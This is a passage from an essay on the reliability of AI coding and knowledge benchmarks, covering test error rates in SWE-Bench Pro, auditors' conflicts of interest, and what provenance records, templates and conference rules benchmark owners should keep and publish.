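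If 8.5% of bad solutions pass the tests and 24% of good ones fail, a model that correctly solves 60% of the tasks scores 0.6 × 76% + 0.4 × 8.5%, or 49%. One that correctly solves 20% scores 22%. Scores are therefore slightly too high for weak models and much too low for strong ones. These errors also shrink every difference between models by about a third, so a real lead of 10 points appears as less than 7.

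Datacurve's audit covered about 900 solutions, but they came from only 30 tasks, and one badly written test can affect all 30 attempts at its task. Any mistakes by the judging model also count as errors in the tests. Datacurve counts solutions while OpenAI counts tasks, so Datacurve's 24% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%.

### What the auditors had to gain

Datacurve made these measurements to promote DeepSWE, its own benchmark, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks written from scratch, with tests that check what a program does rather than how it is written. That design should reduce both kinds of error. But Datacurve chose the judge, ran the comparison and benefited from the result. Within weeks, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, and the score for Codex with GPT-5.5 moved from 65 to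 76. An outside engineer should repeat the comparison on a fresh sample before anyone relies on the exact figures.

OpenAI's own models compete on the tests it audits. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI turned against SWE-Bench Pro because xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI. The timing invites suspicion, especially as OpenAI released a new model the same week. OpenAI was also no longer a close partner of Scale AI. Metz reported that it had begun to phase out their work together in 2025.

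But the audit of 100 random tasks had found serious faults in February, when OpenAI was still recommending the benchmark, and anyone can check the one-space example. A company's motive can explain why it audits a particular test when it does, but it doesn't make a faulty test valid. The greater danger is that developers don't audit the benchmarks on which they do well.

The other auditors also had a stake in the results. FutureHouse's agents lose points whenever they correctly contradict the answer key, so it benefits if people accept that the key is wrong. It also released a smaller set of questions that it had validated itself. The team that wrote the exam benefits from a low error rate. Alibaba tested its own model, Qwen3-Max, on the questions it had repaired, but the model gained 8.2 points overall, less than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2, so there is no sign of favouritism.

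Scale AI does not appear to have published a reply to OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had audited the whole set, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable and reported this in the benchmark's public repository, but got no answer. The benchmark's builders know why they wrote each requirement, so they could probably show that some of the 249 tasks are fair.

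Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its conclusions without the verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, Scale AI can't repair the faulty tasks, other developers can't exclude them and rescore their models, and an outside engineer can't check whether the auditors were right. Zhai and colleagues did release their labels and changes for every question, so a reader who disagrees with the repair to the speculative decoding question can restore the old answer and recalculate the scores.

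## What a benchmark must document so that others can check it

An auditor can often show that an answer is wrong without finding out how it got into the benchmark. The cause matters because if one lawyer made a mistake, the owner has to correct one question, but a faulty rule has probably caused errors in others too.

A benchmark's documentation should let an outsider trace a doubtful item back to the people, sources and instructions behind it, and recompute the quality figures the owner claims. Most published benchmarks probably don't document enough to allow this.

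### What the owner has to keep

For the project as a whole, the owner should state what the benchmark is meant to measure and how its writers chose the topics. If they picked 400 lease questions to expose one model's weaknesses, a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model would correctly answer 60% of the questions shopkeepers ask. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath caused a dispute, so the owner should also name the vendor, whoever paid for the work, and anyone outside the project who has seen the questions or answers.

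Readers also need to know how the vendor recruited and tested its workers, what it paid them and which languages they worked in. "Annotated by experts" is too vague, partly because expertise can cause errors. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which medical experts were more likely than laypeople to mark a text as stating a medical relationship when it didn't, because they already knew the relationship was real. The owner should also keep every version of the guidelines, with the date it took effect and a list of changes.

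Readers need records of how a benchmark was made to check claims about its quality. Suppose the owner of the lease benchmark reports that blind experts reached the official answer on 95% of its 400 questions. The vendor's files might show that lawyers drafted 500 questions, that the blind experts agreed with the official answer on 380, and that the vendor then dropped 100 of the 120 disputed ones. The reported figure is correct (380 of 400), but the experts agreed on only 76% of the questions they saw. Filtering raises agreement even when nobody changes an answer, as it did in HelpSteer2-Preference. The vendor may well have been right to drop the 100 questions, but a reader who knows about them will want to see some, in case the blind experts were wrong and the vendor discarded its hardest questions.

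To recompute both figures, an outsider needs each person's first answer, before any adjudication or filtering, including answers on rejected items. The owner should list the review stages, with the number of items that entered and left each one, and explain how it drew any sample it checked. Finding one error in 60 questions is weak evidence of a low error rate if the project manager chose which questions to check.

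For each item, the provenance record should contain codes identifying the creator and every reviewer, the dates, the version of the guidelines, the source documents, each edit with its reason, and any AI tool used. Totals can't replace this record. For example, expert feedback covers 394 of OfficeTown's 406 tasks, but someone who doubts a particular task needs to know whether it is one of the 12 without feedback.

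### Tracing one wrong answer

The following record belongs to an invented question from the lease benchmark.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | LQ-217 |
| Question | A roof repair costs $26,000. The tenant emailed the landlord about it on day 12. How much does the tenant pay? |
| Official answer | $26,000 |
| Source | Lease 31, clause 14 |
| Creator | C07, 3 March, guidelines 1.2 |
| Review | R03, 5 March, 41 minutes, approved |
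| Blind answer | C15, 6 March: $6,000 |
| Adjudication | A02, 9 March: official answer stands under rule N4 |
| Edits | C07, 10 March: corrected the spelling of "tenant" |
| AI tools | None |
| Final approval | R03, 10 March, guidelines 1.2 |

Four models answer $6,000, so a developer suspects that the official answer of $26,000 is wrong and opens the record. The adjudicator relied on rule N4 in version 1.2 of the guidelines, which reads "Only a signed letter counts as written notice." The tenant sent an email, so under that rule the landlord owes nothing and the tenant pays the full $26,000. Under version 1.3, in force since 16 March, an email counts unless the lease excludes it, so the landlord owes $20,000 and the tenant $6,000. The vendor had logged the new wording as a clarification, so nobody rechecked the earlier items. But it was what Tseng and colleagues call a modification, because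 it changed what counts as correct.

The blind expert was right under the later rule and the adjudicator under the earlier one, so neither needs retraining. The owner should find the other records that cite N4 and received final approval before 16 March, then have a lawyer recheck those questions. If the owner had kept only the final guidelines, it would probably have corrected this one question and not rechecked the others.

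This works only if the software adds new entries without overwriting old ones. Otherwise C15's $6,000 could have disappeared when the adjudicator ruled against it.

### What published papers leave out

Most papers lack much more basic information. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main venues for research on language technology. They found 2,667 annotation tasks and counted each one separately, because a paper may describe one task well and another hardly at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details. The researchers had annotated 41 other papers by hand, and the model agreed with their final labels about as well as two researchers agreed with each other (alpha was 0.61 for the model and 0.59 for the researchers).

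Authors reported how they recruited annotators for 90% of the tasks, and gave the annotators' expertise and the number of items for about 86%. They released the guidelines for only 34%, and reported the annotators' language proficiency for 24% and their training for 19%. An outsider can therefore usually learn roughly who did the work, but not what instructions the annotators followed.

These rates are probably a little too high, because the researchers searched for terms such as "manual annotation", which favours papers that emphasise it. The figures for recruitment and guidelines are among the less reliable, since even the human readers often disagreed about them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues add that a missing detail doesn't prove that the authors skipped the step.

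Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by models. They checked each paper for 20 details about the judging and counted any mention, however brief. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of these details, but the median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20. Only 29% of the papers mentioned the judges' pay, and 46% gave a figure for agreement between judges.

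Only 6% of the papers mentioned filtering the data, for example by removing people who failed attention checks. The other 94% may have kept every answer, or some may have dropped answers without reporting it, and readers can't recompute the results without knowing which.

As a remedy, Mei and colleagues offer a sample paragraph that covers the essentials of their own study in under 200 words. The length is about right, but the figures don't match the rest of the paper. The paragraph gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for yes/no questions, and kappas of 0.25 to 0.3 for multiple-choice questions. The methods section gives 81% and 0.51 for yes/no questions, and kappas of 0.46 to 0.52 for multiple-choice questions, apparently for the same five papers. The paragraph may date from an earlier draft. Readers can't tell from the summary alone which figures are right, but they may be able to find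 out from the code and annotations, which the team has published.

In a survey of 591 dataset papers, Klie and colleagues graded how well projects had managed quality and judged about 30% subpar. Many of these papers described their annotation briefly or not at all, so the figure reflects both poor quality management and poor reporting. One researcher gave all the grades, which makes them consistent but means they can't be compared with a second grader's. In 46% of the labelling projects, Klie and colleagues couldn't determine how the team had settled disagreements between annotators. Several papers referred readers to an appendix that they couldn't find.

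Even widely used benchmarks can be poorly documented. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) studied 30 benchmarks, chosen by citations and by how often model developers used them. Human annotators had worked on 29. The papers for 17 of those gave no information about the annotators' backgrounds, not even a country or level of education, and 15 gave no criteria for selecting annotators. All but one of the 30 were entirely in English, yet only 12 papers stated the language. The paper for MMLU, an exam-style test that developers have often cited when launching models, included none of the details the researchers looked for.

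Kraft and colleagues found that many of the benchmarks mentioned men more than women, and Western places more than others. But they couldn't test whether this reflected who had written the questions, because so few papers reported it.

### What the templates cover

Several templates for documenting data already exist. *Data Statements*, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018, focus on the language and the people who wrote and annotated the texts. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) is a broader list of questions about how a dataset was created, and CrowdWorkSheets has 25 questions about crowdsourced labels.

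In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, which range from design to maintenance. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for tests in which a model takes actions instead of only answering questions. Croissant is a machine-readable file format for describing datasets.

| Template | What it covers of outsourced work | What it omits |
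|---|---|---|
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Who collected the data, including contractors; their pay; whether anyone verified the data | Review stages, guideline versions |
| *Data Statements* | Languages, backgrounds of writers and annotators | Review and correction |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Exact instructions, platform, pay, how individual answers became final labels, whether workers can withdraw their data | Reviewers, subcontractors |
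| BetterBench | How the owner built the benchmark, whether domain experts took part, whom to contact | Pay, individual labels |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Whether success at a task requires the skill in question, and whether the grader recognises success | Who wrote and checked the tasks |
| Croissant, with its "responsible AI" fields | Instructions, quality control, agreement, teams, platforms and AI models | Review history of single items |

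CrowdWorkSheets is the most useful of these for outsourced labels, but it assumes that the dataset's developer chooses the platform and sets the pay. In the Chinese order described earlier, subcontractors kept most of the money, so the buyer could have answered the question about pay honestly but incorrectly.

Turning documentation into a score can hide serious omissions. BetterBench awards 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for each criterion, and Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 reasonably good. A benchmark that got zero on four of the 14 design criteria and full marks on the rest would average 10.7, even if one of the zeros was for never defining the ability it tests.

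A checklist is more useful when it prompts people to admit what they didn't do. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents a test of whether AI agents can improve published machine-learning methods. An appendix goes through the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap.

None of the six templates requires a full history of each item or the number of rejected items. Klie and colleagues looked for a checklist covering all of quality management and found none. People also tend to fill in templates at the end, when the facts are hard to collect. Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 dataset creators for *Building Better Datasets* (2024) and point out that when different people handle different parts of the work, no one person can vouch for every step. A buyer who uses a vendor may not know whom to ask. The contract should therefore require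 each party to fill in its own part of the template during the work.

### What conferences and the law require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a Croissant metadata file with every new dataset (NeurIPS, 2026). The chairs of its Evaluations and Datasets Track announced that the file's "responsible AI" fields became compulsory in 2026 (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). Authors who leave these fields out risk rejection. The fields cover the annotation instructions, the quality control, the teams and platforms, and, "where available", the agreement between annotators. In its online form for these fields, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, NeurIPS also tells authors to give the pay of crowdworkers, the criteria for screening them and the version of any language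 model that helped.

An earlier version of NeurIPS's guidelines listed 20 fields, including separate fields for the number of annotations per item and the annotators' demographics. The final version requires eight, and most facts about annotation go into one of them, largely as free text. This makes the form quicker to complete, but harder for a program to check for missing facts. The conference's validator checks that the file is formatted correctly and the data loads, but can't check whether the statements are true.

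The rules also leave a gap for environments, the most elaborate product that vendors sell. According to NeurIPS, the Croissant requirement doesn't apply to a benchmark that consists only of an environment and introduces no new data. Submissions must still include working code, but readers may never learn who wrote the tasks or checked the verifier.

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences on language technology, has a checklist with five questions about human annotators and participants. They cover the full instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethical review, and demographics. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. Another question covers the authors' own use of AI assistants in research, coding or writing, but no separate question covers chatbots that annotators may have used.

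Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether this checklist, introduced in 2022, had improved reporting. They fitted a trend to the earlier years and compared it with what followed. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but it showed no clear jump in 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards. This doesn't prove that the checklist failed, because NeurIPS had introduced a similar one in 2021 and many authors may already have changed their habits.

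A more basic weakness is that authors fill in the form themselves and, as Mei and colleagues note, reviewers rarely audit the answers. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would from then on appear with accepted papers, so readers can at least compare the answers with the paper.

All these rules bind only people who want to publish at a conference, so a vendor that announces a benchmark on its own website can ignore them. The law does little to help outsiders check such a benchmark. Under the European Union's AI Act, most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the origin of their training and test data, and show it to regulators on request. This duty doesn't extend to benchmark owners, and the public gets only a summary of the training content, so an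 outsider couldn't use the Act to obtain the record for question LQ-217.

### Trade secrets and workers' privacy

Buyers and vendors have good reasons to keep some records private. Guidelines can reveal a model's weaknesses, and a competitor could use a list of specialists to hire them away. But many records are harmless to publish, such as the number of rejected items or the dates of guideline versions. The owner can announce a release date for the sensitive ones, perhaps a year after the benchmark appears, when the model will be out of date.

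A benchmark must name its funders and the people with access to the answers no later than its first scores, because readers need this information to interpret those scores. It must also publish the rules that define a correct answer by then. For example, a developer whose model loses points for treating an email as written notice has to be able to read rule N4.

Workers' privacy is a more serious objection. Díaz and colleagues warn that publishing social and demographic information can make annotators identifiable. In a small team, a few details can be enough. If 20 lawyers come from five states and have four specialisms, there is on average only one lawyer for each combination of state and specialism. The owner should publish separate totals for states and specialisms, and merge any group of fewer than five people. It should also collect only what matters for the task. For a lease question,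 that includes the state where a lawyer practises but not the lawyer's politics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues likewise caution that researchers shouldn't respond to demands for more detail by collecting sensitive data they don't need.

Each writer should be identified by a random code, so that an outsider can see that the same person wrote two doubtful items without learning who it was. ACL Rolling Review gives one-way hashes, strings computed from the original text, as an example of how to anonymise data. Hashes protect lawyers' names poorly, because anyone could download a public register of lawyers, hash every name and look for matches. Public records should also give dates instead of exact times, which could reveal a worker's time zone and habits.

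Even random codes do not make contractors fully anonymous, since colleagues may recognise a writer's style. The vendor should keep the list that links codes to names, but store it separately from the quality scores. Scale AI's openly shared spreadsheets are an example of what can happen otherwise. Destroying the list would be even safer, but then nobody could find the work of a contractor who asks to withdraw it.

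### Test items that must stay secret

A question's record contains its answer, so publishing the record for a held-out question would spoil that question for testing. NeurIPS allows a private held-out set if the authors describe it and the public part is the paper's main contribution. The benchmark's owner can publish full records for the public questions and only totals for the private ones, then release the private records when it retires those questions.

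Readers must trust those totals unless an auditor with private access checks them. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, draws a random sample of the held-out questions, has a lawyer re-solve them blind and then reads each question's record. Auditing 50 questions costs $11,250, at $200 for each attempt and $25 for 15 minutes with each record. If none of the 50 is faulty, the fault rate across all the held-out questions is probably below 6%. The auditor then publishes the method, the result, who paid for the audit and anything the owner refused to show.

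The owner can publish a hash of the whole private file on the day of release. Changing a single character would change the hash, so the auditor can later confirm that the file is unchanged. The hash does not reveal the questions, because a file of several hundred unpublished questions, unlike a name, is far too long to guess.

### What the records cost

Record-keeping is cheap if it starts on the first day. The work form can save codes, dates, guideline versions and edits automatically. Suppose the creator and the reviewer each spend three minutes per question noting sources, rules and reasons. For 400 questions, this takes 40 hours and costs $4,000. That is $10 per question, while writing and checking a question costs well over $500. Reconstructing the records a year later may be impossible, because the contractors have left and the vendor may have deleted the drafts.

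Mei and colleagues accept that a team testing new models in quick succession may reasonably put speed before documentation, but they want it to make that choice openly. This seems right for a developer's internal tests, but speed is a poor excuse for under-documenting a benchmark that customers use to choose between models.

Looking for gaps in other people's documentation has also become cheap. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent €8,300 to have a model check about 2,000 papers, or roughly €4 each, while reading by hand cost more than €100 per paper. The model's answers differed from the final human labels about one time in five. A conference could therefore use such a model to send authors questions, but shouldn't reject papers based on its answers alone.

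### A minimum list and a fuller one

Even a small research group can publish the following with a benchmark:

- the purpose, the languages and how the writers chose the topics
- who paid, which vendor supplied the workers, and who outside the project has seen the questions or answers
- how the vendor recruited, tested and paid creators, annotators and reviewers
- the final guidelines, with a dated list of changes
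- the review stages, with the number of items that entered, changed and dropped out at each
- agreement before and after any filtering, with the number of people and items behind each figure
- how the owner sampled items for its quality checks, and what it found
- for each public item, codes for the creator and reviewers, the date of final approval, the version of the guidelines and any AI tools used
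- an address for reporting errors, and a log of corrections

With this list, an outsider could connect question LQ-217 to the change in rule N4, but couldn't recompute the agreement figures. If buyers or regulators rely on the scores, the owner should add the following, and show an auditor whatever it can't publish:

- the full text of every version of the guidelines
- the first answer each person gave, including on rejected items
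- the rejected items themselves, with the reason for each rejection
- the sources, edits and adjudication of every item, with the rules that the adjudicator applied
- any subcontractors, and what the workers actually received per hour, counting unpaid time
- the text before and after any AI tool changed it
- code that recomputes every published quality figure from the raw answers
- a hash of the held-out set, and the date or event that will trigger its release
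- the report of an auditor who had access to the private items
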